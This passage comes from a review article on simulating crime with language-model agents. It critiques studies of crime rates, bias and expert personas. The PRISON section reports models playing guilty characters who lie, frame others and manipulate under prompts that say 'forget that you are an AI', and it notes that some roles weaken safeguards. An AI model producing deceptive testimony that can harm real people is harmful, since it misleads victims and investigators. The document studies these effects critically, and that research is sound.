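Describing the punishment in the prompt had an equally absolute effect. In some runs, Wang, Chen and colleagues told the agents what would happen to someone who committed the crime, from no legal consequences to more than seven years in prison. Crime rose sharply when there were no consequences. When the prompt described serious consequences, such as one or two years in prison, Qwen's agents in Country A committed no crimes in any of the scenes. The researchers treat the decline as evidence of realistic deterrence. A decline is plausible, but a drop to zero isn't, because many people in prison knew they could be sent there. The same model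 can therefore produce roughly the recorded amount of crime or none, depending on one sentence in the prompt.

### Under-reporting or stereotype

Both models simulated far more crime in Country D than its police recorded. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that the models are right, because police in poorer countries miss more offences. Police do miss many crimes, but a model that had only learned to associate poor countries with violence would produce the same excess.

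The equation for recorded crime provides a test of the argument. If the models reveal the true amount of crime, their figures should match on how much worse the police records are in one country than in another. Assuming that people meet the scenes equally often in both countries, Qwen's theft figures imply that police in Country D are 8 times less likely than police in Country A to record a theft, while Llama's imply that they are 79 times less likely.

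The conflict is worse for assault in Country C, where Llama's figures imply that an assault is about 79 times less likely to be recorded than in Country A, while Qwen's imply no clear difference. These multiples are inexact because the recorded rates are tiny and heavily rounded, but the rounding affects both models equally, so it can't explain the difference between them. At least one model's excess must come from something other than under-reporting.

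Poverty is another possible explanation. Agents in Country D had much lower incomes and less schooling than agents in Country A, and their profiles also described a different society. The gap was large among drug users, with Qwen choosing the assault for 0.9% of them in Country A and 28.3% in Country D. To separate the causes, a researcher could take one drug user's profile and change only the country, keeping income and education the same. If Qwen still chose violence more often for Country D, the next step would be to compare the results with a survey of victims there, which would include crimes that never reached the police. Without both steps, unreported crime and a bias in the model against Country D explain the data equally well.

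The study's finding about immigrants has the same problem. In Country A, 2.4% of immigrant agents chose sex work, compared with 1.6% of the others. Wang, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that language models understand the economic and legal pressures on immigrants, but the difference could just as well reflect a stereotype. The evidence for any effect is also thin, because the 2.4% is only about 34 agents, and in Country B the two groups' rates were 2.07% and 2.06%.

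The scene is also a poor test of the claim because it places every agent in a foreign city with little money, a situation that fits an immigrant better than someone who has never left home. The paper describes the result as consistent with real statistics but gives none, and it notes elsewhere that no crime rate for prostitution is available.

Its findings on immigrants and theft are even less stable. In one breakdown for Country A, immigrants steal in 0.14% of cases and others in 1.14%. In a second breakdown for the same country, the figures are 1.02% and 1.12%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone interprets the conclusion that immigrants in the simulation steal less.

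### Guilty characters from crime films

*Law in Silico* records only which option the model picks. *PRISON*, by Wu, Hong and colleagues (2025), is a large test of direct imitation that examines what a model says when it plays an offender. They took plots from ten well-regarded crime films, including *Knives Out* and *Se7en*, and had GPT-4o rewrite them as 60 scenes with new names and settings. None of the models they tested could identify the films from the rewritten scenes.

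Eight models then played the guilty characters for up to five turns each, writing the characters' private thoughts and then their words. GPT-4o, with access to all the information, labelled each sentence for five traits: lying about known facts, framing an innocent person, manipulating someone's feelings, faking an emotion and excusing one's own wrongdoing. At least one trait appeared in 55.5% of the sentences. Manipulation was the most common, and framing someone was among the rarest. According to the paper's text, every model was above 50%, but its detailed results show GPT-4o at 46% and Qwen2.5-72B at 48%. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate, 65%.

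In half of the runs, the prompt instructed the model to commit a further crime. Without that instruction, the rate fell only from 57.8% to 53.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models show criminal tendencies even when nobody asks for them.

The rest of the prompt still called for them. It included instructions to "forget that you are an AI" and to embody a character who, in many scenes, had already done something terrible and had strong reasons to hide it. One was a respected businessman who wanted to conceal a car crash and an affair. Removing the last instruction left all of this in place. A model that made him confess at once would arguably be disobeying the prompt, so much of the 53.1% may be competent role-play.

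The researchers also ran harmless scenes about subjects such as diet and music, where only 0.48% of sentences showed a trait. This helps check that GPT-4o didn't find the traits in every kind of scene. But these scenes removed the guilt, the danger and the police all at once, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the role. A better control would put an innocent suspect in the same interview, because frightened innocent people also hide their feelings and blame others, and a model might write them as shifty just because they are in a crime story.

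Models also showed criminal traits in more sentences when the story involved a planned murder (62.5%) than when it began with an accident (51.8%). Characters who had planned a murder had more to lie about, so the difference seems to come from the models following the story they were given.

None of these figures can show that models produce too much wrongdoing, because the study has no human offenders to compare them with. A real suspect might lie in a third of sentences or in nearly all of them. *PRISON* is more informative about safety, because deceptive testimony that someone gets from a chatbot by describing a guilty character can harm a victim even if the chatbot was only playing a role.

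### The same models as detectives

Wu and colleagues next had the models play the detective and label the suspects' sentences. The detective read part of the scene and the suspect's spoken words, but not the suspect's thoughts. On average, the models' labels exactly matched those of GPT-4o, which saw everything, for only 44% of sentences. The researchers conclude that models are better at producing criminal behaviour than at recognising it.

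The detective's prompt may have caused part of this failure. It instructed the model to report a trait only if every criterion was met, and one criterion for a lie was that the suspect's written thoughts, which detectives couldn't see, stated an intention to mislead. A model that followed the rules strictly would have reported no lies. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close, finding 1 of 81 lies in the scenes with a criminal instruction. GPT-4o was the best detective, at 54%, but it had also written the reference answers used to score the detectives.

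On 20 sampled cases, 100 volunteers from an online panel scored 73.1% and the models 42.5%, but these scores may not be comparable. The volunteers had to decide whether a sentence showed one named trait, so random guessing would be right half the time. The models scored below that, which suggests that they still had to match all five labels.

The researchers prompted the three weakest models with criminal pasts, on the theory that offenders are good at spotting deception, but this didn't help. In scenes with a criminal instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 38.3% without a criminal past and between 34.1% and 37.5% with one. The other two models showed no consistent gain. This is evidence against giving a detective a criminal persona, but the researchers didn't test an expert persona, such as a forensic psychologist, or a prompt without the impossible criterion.

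### Villains who shout

A model can produce plenty of wrongdoing and still portray it badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models play characters of different moral types. They selected 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The prompt cast the model as "an expert actor", but it is still an in-character prompt despite the word "expert".

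A second language model looked for behaviour that didn't fit the character and deducted 1 to 5 points for each lapse. The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total of the deductions, $D_m$ the largest single deduction and $T$ the number of turns the character spoke. The last term compensates longer performances for having more chances to go wrong.

| Moral level | Average score | Third-person prompt | First-person prompt |
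|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 3.19 | 3.13 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 3.10 | 3.08 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.60 | 2.61 |

The average fell at every step, but not by much. If the other terms in the formula are equal, the gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains corresponds to about 1.2 extra deduction points per character, roughly one minor lapse. Most of the fall came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models had more trouble with selfishness than with the further shift to malice.

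That is relevant to crime simulations because few offenders resemble Joffrey. Dan, who is short of money and holding a jar of coffee, could be a flawed but good man or an egoist, depending on how the model fills in his character. These results suggest that a model would play the flawed but good Dan better than the egoist. It might therefore simulate theft from need more faithfully than theft from greed, though nobody has tested this.

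Yi and colleagues also describe how the portrayals go wrong. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into the tower of an equally scheming king. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two insult, threaten and shove each other. GLM-4.6, which played villains best, wrote a wary exchange in which each probed the other for weaknesses. The researchers say that replacing subtle malice with crude aggression is a common failure. It would be a serious one for a criminologist, because fraud and coercive relationships depend on patience and charm, which a simulated fraudster who shouted at the victims would lack.

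The first-person and third-person prompts, worded "You are the character" and "You are playing the role of" the character, gave almost the same results. An expert frame might still make a difference, because both prompts had the model perform as the character.

The researchers attribute the fall to safety training, which teaches models to avoid deceit and manipulation. This would explain why deceitful, hypocritical and selfish villains received especially large penalties, and why Claude Opus 4.1, from a developer known for safety training, ranked only 16th of 18 for villains. Other results fit less well. Loyal characters received larger penalties than cruel or manipulative ones, even among the moral paragons, although no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. Qwen3-Max ranked last, below all the Claude models. The study also tested no base models, so it can't separate the effect of post-training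 from other reasons why villains might be hard to write.

Both role-play studies tested DeepSeek-V3, though perhaps in different versions. It showed criminal traits more often than any other model in *PRISON*, yet its villains ranked 17th of 18 in *Too Good to be Bad*. The results are compatible because *PRISON* counts deceptive sentences, while *Too Good to be Bad* measures whether the deception suits the character. Counting thefts in a simulated city is closer to *PRISON*'s method and would not show whether the thieves were convincing.

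### Two opposing pressures

Two pressures on a model that plays an offender may help explain these results. The first comes from pretraining, because crime is more common in news and fiction than in life. In fiction, an angry man holding a bottle usually uses it. A model that continues the bar scene as a story would tend to choose violence, which may be why Llama did so far more often than police records would suggest. The second comes from the criminal role itself, which can lead a model to go further than the plot needs. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigned models crimes in a simulated world and found that 13.9% of runs involved more force or damage than the task required.

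The other pressure comes from post-training, which rewards helpful and harmless replies. It seems to have regained influence during the conversations in *PRISON*. With a criminal instruction, the share of GPT-4o's sentences that showed a criminal trait fell from 60% in the first turn to 36% in the fifth, as the model began to mention morality and the law in its written thoughts, although nothing in the prompt had made the character more honest. A simulation that questioned its agents for longer would record more remorse for reasons irrelevant to criminology.

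Economic games provide better evidence that post-training changes models' predictions of human behaviour. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions, using 10,050 decisions by people who were bargaining, negotiating, buying from a possibly dishonest seller or playing repeated games of cooperation. The study measured how well the probability each model assigned to each choice correlated with what people did. The base version predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained version in 22.

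People in those games bear grudges and retaliate. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of and away from what they actually do. Asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't close the gap. But in one-round games the post-trained versions were the better predictors about four times as often as the base versions, and they were better at predicting choices between lotteries.

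None of the decisions involved crime, and it is unclear which result would carry over to it. A single scene with a handbag is more like a one-round game, while an offender who has met the same shopkeeper or police officer ten times is more like a player in a repeated game. The study also measures how closely predictions match human choices, not whether models choose wrongdoing too rarely. It is therefore evidence that a shift exists, but it doesn't show how large the shift is for theft or assault.

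A simple model shows why the two pressures make simulated crime rates so unstable. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a real person offends in some scene, and $p$ the probability that the language model has them offend. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + s - h$$

where $s$ is the push towards crime from stories and $h$ the push against it from post-training. The simulation is accurate whenever $s$ equals $h$, even if both are large.

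Suppose 2% of real people would steal in a certain shop, however the scene is written, and both pressures equal 2. The model gives the right answer, 2%. If the researcher rewrites the scene in flat, factual language and $s$ drops to 0, the simulated theft rate falls to 0.3%. If the researcher instead keeps the dramatic language but tells the model to forget that it is an AI, and $h$ drops to 0, the simulated rate rises to 13%.

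Researchers who adjust a prompt until the simulated total matches police records may only have found a wording at which the two pressures cancel out. With the same wording, the pressures may not cancel out for another crime. In Country A, Llama's theft rate was within 25% of the recorded rate, but the same prompt template produced an assault rate 46 times the recorded one.

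## Asking the model to reason as an expert

Asking the model to reason as an expert instead of in character is another change of wording, so it can alter the balance between stories in the pretraining data, which push the model towards crime, and post-training, which pushes it away. CrimeMind's criminologist prompt is meant to reduce direct imitation, but a model answering as a criminologist can still overestimate how often Romanians steal.

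### Four changes in one prompt

Replacing "You are Dan" with "You are a criminologist" changes the speaker, the task, the training text that the prompt resembles, and perhaps whether the model answers at all. If the two prompts produce different answers, we can't tell from that comparison which of these changes is responsible. Some studies have varied one or two of these factors, mostly on subjects other than crime.

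Having the model speak as a criminologist instead of as Dan reduces direct imitation almost by definition. "I put it under my coat" becomes "He will probably put it under his coat", so a fall in first-person wrongdoing may show only that the model followed its instructions. The output can still be harmful, because if the prompt asks how Dan would get past the security tags, the criminologist's answer could help a thief as much as Dan's would.

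Models seem to be slightly more accurate when asked to predict a person's answer than when asked to choose one as that person. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, had three Qwen3 models answer a survey question about which political party German respondents felt closest to. The original prompt told the model to "fully immerse" itself in the respondent's persona. Another told the model that it was analysing survey responses and should predict the respondent's most likely answer. They repeated this with six amounts of personal information, from none to the full profile.

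The prediction prompt was more accurate in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and its average gain across all 18 was 2.5 percentage points. The largest gain, 8.5 points, came when the model had no information about the respondent, which is an odd case for either method. Excluding the no-information cases, the average gain was 2.2 points. The prediction prompt also beat a shorter role-play prompt in every comparison.

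More accurate predictions for individuals may not produce more accurate totals. With the original prompt, the largest model's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 38.9% when the researchers increased the profile from 60% to 80% of the available attributes. But the distance between the simulated and real party shares also grew, from 0.13 to 0.19, on a scale where 0 means identical shares and 1 means no overlap. Wang, Wang and colleagues report only individual accuracy for the prediction prompt, so it is unclear whether predicting also improves the totals that a crime simulator needs.

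*CLASH* (2025) reports a similar advantage for the third person in high-stakes dilemmas. Models performed worse when the prompt put the dilemma in the first person, and in most settings they were easier to steer towards a particular value with a third-person prompt. The first person worked better for steering them towards safety over self-esteem, which the paper attributes to training that had already emphasised safety. An in-character prompt might likewise bring out more of a model's safety training than a request for a forecast would, and so produce too few thefts.

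Changing only the grammatical person of the prompt, and not the task, has much less effect. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts such as "You are a Hispanic woman" and "Think of a Hispanic woman" in five models. In both cases the model wrote a self-description or a social media biography as that person. The researchers counted the words that distinguished each group's texts from those of white or male personas, and measured how much the counts differed between groups.

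Describing the persona in the third person did not significantly change this disparity in any of the five models. An interview format, in which the persona states its race and gender in answer to questions, reduced it in all five, as did using a title and surname instead of an explicit group label.

Switching the prompt from the second person ("You are") to the third ("Think of") made one stereotype much more common in one model and much less common in another. When English prompts explicitly named the group, OLMo-2-32B wrote 72.2% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English after "You are" and 98.8% after "Think of". In the smaller OLMo-2-7B, the share fell from 31.0% to 3.8%. Asking the model to reason as an expert changes the task as well as the pronoun, so its effects may differ, but these results are a reason not to expect distance from the character to remove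 stereotypes by itself.

The expert frame also makes the prompt resemble criminology more than crime fiction. CrimeMind's prompt adds to this by asking how the offender's profile fits strain theory, social learning theory and rational choice theory. Strain theory attributes crime to the pressure on people who can't reach their goals by legitimate means, and social learning theory attributes it to what people learn from those around them. Rational choice theory treats an offence as a decision that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A model could use strain theory to raise its estimate for a poor person and social learning theory to raise it for someone from a district with a lot of recorded crime. Ethnicity isn't part of either theory, but in a segregated city both could widen the difference between the model's estimates for different ethnic groups.

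Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of theory by removing the reasoning steps based on routine activity theory. The hit rate fell and the average error rose, but a measure of how well the model matched the overall distribution of crime improved slightly, from 0.0838 to 0.0754 (lower is better). Theory therefore helped on most measures, though the experiment tested the reasoning steps rather than the criminologist role.

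A role can also affect whether the model answers. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) gave models a "safety monitor" role and tested them on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. The refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. That is an improvement in a chatbot, but in a crime simulation it could leave the city with fewer offenders because the model refuses to play them. Other roles can weaken a model's safeguards.

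A criminologist role might reduce refusals, since asking a model to predict a theft is more ordinary than asking it to commit one. The effect probably depends on the model's training. Hu, Rostami and Thomason tested two models that had lost their safety training when their developers trained them further on reasoning examples, and these models refused nothing in any role. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), which gave three models different roles and measured their environmental attitudes, also found large differences between models. Grok 4.1 responded most strongly to the assigned role and GPT 5.2 least. Researchers who find a role that works in one model therefore have to test it again when they switch to another.

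### The same profile and the same weights

The criminologist receives the same facts about Dan as the model that plays him, including his nationality if the profile gives it.

The choice of facts can matter a great deal. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, built profiles of people from their behaviour in economic games and tested which features helped a model predict how other people would play under new rules. In all three kinds of game, a profile with just the best feature gave better predictions than no profile or a general-purpose persona. Adding more features brought no clear benefit, and several features made the predictions worse than no profile.

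No one has tested CrimeMind's race and gender fields this way. If those fields make its predictions worse, asking the model to reason as an expert won't remove the source of the error, because the fields will still be in the prompt.

The expert frame doesn't change the model's weights either, so what it learned about Romanians and theft is still there. A criminologist role could weaken the influence of an old association, but it could also bring in associations that writing in Dan's voice would not, such as a partly memorized table of arrests by nationality.

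### Measuring the group gap

To find out whether a frame reduces group bias, a researcher can run a swap test under each frame and compare the results. For a frame $F$, the group gap is

$$G(F) = P(\text{crime} \mid A, x, F) - P(\text{crime} \mid B, x, F)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two groups and $x$ is everything else in the profile and the scene. If the frame removes group bias, $G(F)$ is zero for every $x$.

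The table continues the example of the criminologist who gives a British Dan a 15% chance of stealing and a Romanian Dan 30%. It adds invented results for the same model in character.

| Frame | Romanian Dan steals | British Dan steals | Group gap | Replies with first-person theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In character | 26% | 20% | 6 points | 23% |
| Expert | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 0% |

The expert frame eliminates first-person theft here, but the gap between British and Romanian agents more than doubles. With equal numbers of each in the simulation, the overall theft rate barely changes, from 23% to 22.5%. A researcher who looked only at the total and a few transcripts would conclude that the frame had worked.

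This could happen because the two frames make different facts seem relevant. A model playing Dan has to account for the coffee and the guard, while one playing a criminologist may also consider arrest rates. If it has learned to associate Romanians with more arrests, it may cite that as a reason for the higher estimate, despite the problems with arrest data. The criminologist frame could equally narrow the gap if the model drew on criminologists who argue that nationality is a poor guide to behaviour.

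A smaller gap in percentage points isn't always fairer. Suppose 30% of group $A$ and 20% of group $B$ steal when the model answers in character, and asking it to reason as an expert lowers these figures to 3% and 2%. The gap falls from 10 points to 1, but members of group $A$ still steal 1.5 times as often and, if the groups are the same size, still commit 60% of the thefts.

This kind of improvement would not show up in CrimeMind's results, but the bias would. Zeng and colleagues normalise the simulated crime counts before comparing them with police data. This removes any fall that affects every group by the same proportion, so the map depends on the ratio between the groups. Researchers should therefore report the ratio as well as the gap.

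### A linguist's role in a dialect test

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to $G(F)$ with and without an assigned role. The researchers wrote 15 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in African American English and Standard American English. Three models answered eight questions about the writer of each sentence, such as which adjectives fitted them, whether to trust them with an important task and whether they were likely to get into trouble. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for bias. The gap is the average score for African American English minus the average for Standard American English.

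| Model | Gap with no role | Gap with the role |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The prompt gave the model the role of "an unbiased linguistic analyst and safety-aware assistant" and also told it to base its answer on the content, "not on dialect or stereotypes". The researchers didn't test the role without this instruction, so Claude Haiku's improvement could come entirely from the instruction, which CrimeMind's criminologist prompt doesn't contain.

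The changes are also uncertain because each average covers 120 answers with widely varying scores. If those answers are independent, the standard error is about 0.5 for the change in Claude Haiku's gap and 0.4 for the change in Llama's. The 1.36 fall in Claude Haiku's gap is therefore probably more than chance, but the 0.28 rise in Llama's could easily be chance. Llama's gap grew because its bias score for Standard American English fell from 2.33 to 2.08, while its score for African American English stayed at about 3.5.

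Results on individual questions show why the gap between dialects needs its own measurement. Without the expert role, Claude Haiku refused to trust 11 of the 15 writers of Standard American English and 12 of the 15 writers of African American English. With the role, it refused to trust two more writers of each dialect, so the difference stayed the same. Llama trusted 11 writers of Standard American English with or without the role, but the role reduced the number of African American English writers it trusted from 7 to 4.

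Of the eight questions, the closest to a forecast of crime was whether the writer was likely to get into trouble. Even without a role, the models answered "unlikely" for nearly every writer in both dialects. That left almost no gap for the role to reduce, so the study provides little evidence on the judgement a crime simulator needs. Its 15 sentence pairs were also imperfectly matched. For example, "I am exhausted" and "I be tired as hell" differ in politeness as well as dialect.

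### A kinder tone and an unchanged gap

*The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) tested whether giving a model a pleasant personality makes it fairer, using GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompts told each model to act as someone high or low in one of six personality traits, such as agreeableness or honesty. The study looked for bias in the models' free writing, answers to questions and word associations.

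For the free writing, the models continued sentences about people from different groups, and a program scored how positive each continuation was from −1 to 1. If $\mu_i$ is the average score for group $i$ and there are $K$ groups, the gap between groups is

$$\text{BGSG} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

The gap is the average difference in score over all pairs of groups. If three groups score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the gap is 0.2. A persona that raised every score by 0.2 would make the writing warmer about everyone but leave the gap unchanged. Feng and colleagues subtract the gap without a persona from the gap with one, so a positive result means the persona widened the gap.

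They made 144 of these comparisons, and only a small minority showed a reliable change. With 95% confidence intervals, about seven would appear reliable by chance even if personas had no effect. Some changes went in opposite directions within one model. In GPT-4o-mini, for example, high agreeableness narrowed the gap between racial groups by 0.11, while high openness widened the gap between religious groups by 0.09. The largest reliable change was in LLaMA, where low agreeableness widened the gender gap by 0.28. Most of the gaps did not reliably change, although the researchers say in the paper's subtitle that personas redistribute bias.

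The question-answering test used ambiguous situations in which the right answer was "unknown". Scores ran from −100 to 100, with positive scores for errors that followed a stereotype. Without a persona, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 on race and gender but 46.7 on socioeconomic status and 70.0 on physical appearance. The personas mostly left such biases in place or strengthened them. LLaMA scored 100 on both socioeconomic status and physical appearance when it played someone low in honesty. A model that passes a test for racial bias might therefore still be biased against Dan because he is out of work.

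In the word-association test, all three models averaged between 0.93 and 1.00 without a persona, close to the maximum stereotype score of 1. Most personas did not change the scores, although they had plenty of room to fall. The researchers always took the model's most likely answer, so they could have missed smaller shifts in probability.

Feng and colleagues tested only short descriptions of personality, and they caution that longer prompts or fine-tuning might have more effect. An occupation could also work differently from a personality trait, because a criminologist's job gives the model a reason to think about group statistics that agreeableness doesn't. The study is therefore good evidence that a kinder tone doesn't imply fairer treatment, but weaker evidence about whether a criminologist role would raise or lower the gap between groups.

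### Expert roles and accuracy

Another argument for the expert frame is that an expert should make better forecasts, but studies of exam questions offer only limited support for this. In *Principled Personas*, nine models answered questions in subjects such as law, psychology and mathematics, with and without a matching expert role. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. But when Gemma-2-27B played very specialised experts, it did worse in 22% of the tasks, twice the share in which it improved.

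In many tasks, models performed about equally well whether they were asked to reason as experts in the right subject, a related subject or an unrelated one. Each step towards a closer match added an average of 0.2 percentage points. A model asked to reason as an "expert in marine biology" might therefore predict Dan's behaviour almost as well as one asked to reason as a criminologist.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason found that expert roles made factual answers less accurate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when the prompt told it to act as a maths expert. The researchers suggest that the role makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on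 recalling facts, though they did not test that explanation directly.

The same roles improved the models' scores in five of eight categories of open-ended task, including writing and extracting information. The benefits often came from structure, format and tone, and longer descriptions helped more. In a crime simulator, the criminologist's report could therefore become better organised while its forecast became less accurate.

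These studies used different models, questions and role descriptions, and any of these differences could explain why one found mostly harmless effects and the other a consistent loss. Neither measured the kind of accuracy that a simulator needs. An exam question has a correct answer, but a forecast that Dan has a 15% chance of stealing is accurate only if about 15% of people in his position would steal.

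### What the frame is good for, and what it costs

The expert frame needs no training data or access to the model's weights, so a researcher can use it with a commercial model over the internet. It also lets the model give a probability, which would be unnatural in an in-character reply. If it reduced refusals for every group, it would remove one source of false differences between groups.

The criminologist's reasons can help an auditor. If a reply cites Dan's Romanian nationality as a reason he is more likely to steal, the auditor has found a problem without running a swap test. However, a reply that leaves out his nationality doesn't show that the model ignored it.

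The main scientific problem is that the simulation then reflects an expert's theory of offenders rather than how offenders actually behave. CrimeMind's prompt tells the model, in its role as a criminologist, that an unsafe-looking area may encourage crime. If the simulated offenders then commit more crimes in such areas, the result partly repeats the instruction and can't count as independent support for the theory. Policy experiments have the same problem. A model trained on text saying patrols deter thieves will probably predict fewer thefts when the prompt mentions more patrols, whether or not real thieves would notice them.

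An expert's account may also be tidier than the behaviour it describes. Some people steal because they are drunk, bored or showing off to a friend, and might struggle to explain it afterwards. A criminologist who has to justify every forecast could lean towards predicting offenders with clear motives and sensible plans. A model answering in character may not do better, since it relies on other people's stories about thieves, but it may make different errors.

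Professional language can make a stereotype harder to recognise. A police analyst would probably object to "Romanians steal", but might accept that Dan's "background is consistent with elevated risk". If the model bases both statements on the same association, the second is more dangerous because someone may act on it. *Principled Personas* warns that expert roles may lead users to overestimate a model's reliability, and its results give users little reason to trust a model more when it is assigned such a role.

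### The missing experiment

The studies of dialect, personality and exam questions can't replace the comparison missing from the CrimeMind paper, because none of them had a criminologist predict what an offender would do. The experiment needs two frames and two groups, which makes four versions of each case:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In character | "You are Dan", Romanian | "You are Dan", British |
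| Expert | "You are a criminologist", Dan is Romanian | "You are a criminologist", Dan is British |

A program could generate many profiles that vary in age, income, criminal record and situation, then write each one in all four versions. The facts and their order should stay the same across versions. Both frames should end with the same choice of whether Dan pays, puts the coffee back or walks out with it. The researchers should use the simulation's normal sampling settings and count refusals separately.

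The main result for group bias is the difference between the two gaps:

$$D = G(\text{expert}) - G(\text{in character})$$

In the invented results for Dan, $D$ is 15 − 6 = 9 points, so the expert frame makes the bias worse. Measuring $D$ takes more data than a single swap test because chance affects all four versions. If about 16% of the replies end in theft, an 80% chance of detecting a $D$ of 5 points would require roughly 1,700 replies to each version, or 6,800 in total. That is about a seventh of the number of prompts in one run of CrimeMind.

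Direct imitation needs a separate score from harmful advice. Human raters could record whether each reply describes committing the theft in the first person and whether it contains advice that would help a real thief. If the expert prompt removed only the first-person thefts, it would have changed the narration but left the advice, which is the more serious risk.

Fidelity is the hardest part, because it requires evidence of what people do in the same situation. Researchers could show the written scenes to people who have shoplifted and ask what they would do. These people may misremember or misrepresent themselves, but their answers would at least come from offenders. The researchers should then calculate the error for each group separately. If 20% of real people in both groups would steal, the invented criminologist's estimates are 10 points too high for Romanians and 5 points too low for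 Britons, even though the overall rate of 22.5% is close.

Two more prompts would help explain any improvement. One would ask for the same forecast without assigning a role, and the other would assign an irrelevant role, such as an expert in marine biology. If both forecasts were as good as the criminologist's, the benefit would come from asking the model to predict rather than role-play. Researchers could then drop the criminologist role, whose professional tone makes stereotypes sound like research findings.

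## Removing attributes, warning against bias and asking for more reasoning

A researcher could delete Dan's nationality from the prompt instead of changing the model's role. They could also warn the model against discrimination, have it reason for longer, or give it much more information about each person. None of these remedies involves retraining the model that makes the decisions. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, charging decisions and question-answering tests, so it may apply only partly to simulated crime.

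### Deleting race and gender

This remedy would remove two fields from CrimeMind's step 1 prompt. The simulator would then automatically pass a swap test on race, because the prompt would contain no race to swap. But other facts in the profile, such as the address, criminal record and income, can be proxies, meaning they carry information about the deleted attribute.

Suppose a biased model gives members of group A a 20% chance of stealing and members of group B 12% in identical circumstances. The groups are the same size and live in two equally large districts. Nine in ten residents of Eastgate belong to A, and nine in ten residents of Westgate belong to B. The researcher deletes the group but leaves the district. If the model averages over the groups a resident might belong to, its estimate for anyone in Eastgate is

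$$0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 19.2\%$$

and its estimate for anyone in Westgate is 12.8%. The average for group A across both districts is now 18.6%, and for group B it is 13.4%. Deletion has narrowed the gap from 8 points to about 5. It has also raised the estimate for members of B who live in Eastgate from 12% to 19.2%, so they now suffer from a prejudice against their neighbours.

Models can recognise proxies. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering to anonymous Singaporean résumés. The models they tested scored between 0.925 and 0.997 out of 1 at identifying the intended ethnicity. In hiring decisions, 18 models tended to favour details associated with Chinese and white men, even though every version of a résumé had the same qualifications. When the researchers removed the details one type at a time,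 with languages last, one model's score for identifying ethnicity fell sharply only at the final step. This made it seem that deleting the language field would solve the problem.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this by giving 620 résumés the same language line and varying only the sentences about community work, activities and interests. Models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They always succeeded with explicit cues, but with the faintest cues the success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models.

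But recognising a background is different from acting on it. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the résumés for suitability, any common effect of ethnicity was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The models also shortlisted nearly everyone, so the test had little chance of detecting discrimination. When the models had to choose between two résumés, some groups seemed to do far worse than Anglo candidates, but the difference disappeared once the models could declare a tie. Without that option, they mostly chose whichever résumé came first. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so this flaw can't fully explain their results. It could also affect CrimeMind, whose offenders choose a victim from a list, so an auditor should shuffle that list before interpreting a preference as prejudice.

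Some proxies for race are hard to delete. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that in lending decisions, a university's name activated the same layers of a model as an explicit mention of race. Dialect is another proxy, and *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports penalties for African American English in all 19 models tested.

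### Race-blind charging in California

California has tried attribute removal in real criminal cases. A 2022 law requires prosecutors to make an initial decision about charges from a police report without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, evaluated bc2, a program they developed to redact these reports. It uses a language model to find the narrative in each report and replace the relevant details with placeholders. It also removes locations, hairstyles and hair and eye colour, which the law doesn't require. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

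In a test on 1,067 reports, 3.3% of narratives contained at least one detail that the law covers but bc2 missed. The figure was 6.7% when locations were also counted. These rates may be slightly too low, because the researchers had used the same reports to find and fix the program's errors.

They also tested how well someone could guess an arrested person's race from what remained in the reports. A language model rated the clues in 1,445 reports, and the researchers trained statistical models on those ratings to predict whether the person was non-white. The table shows how often a statistical model would rate a random non-white person as more likely to be non-white than a random white person from the same county. Random guessing would do so half the time.

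| Information available | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82.1% |
| After removing what the law requires | 70.2% |
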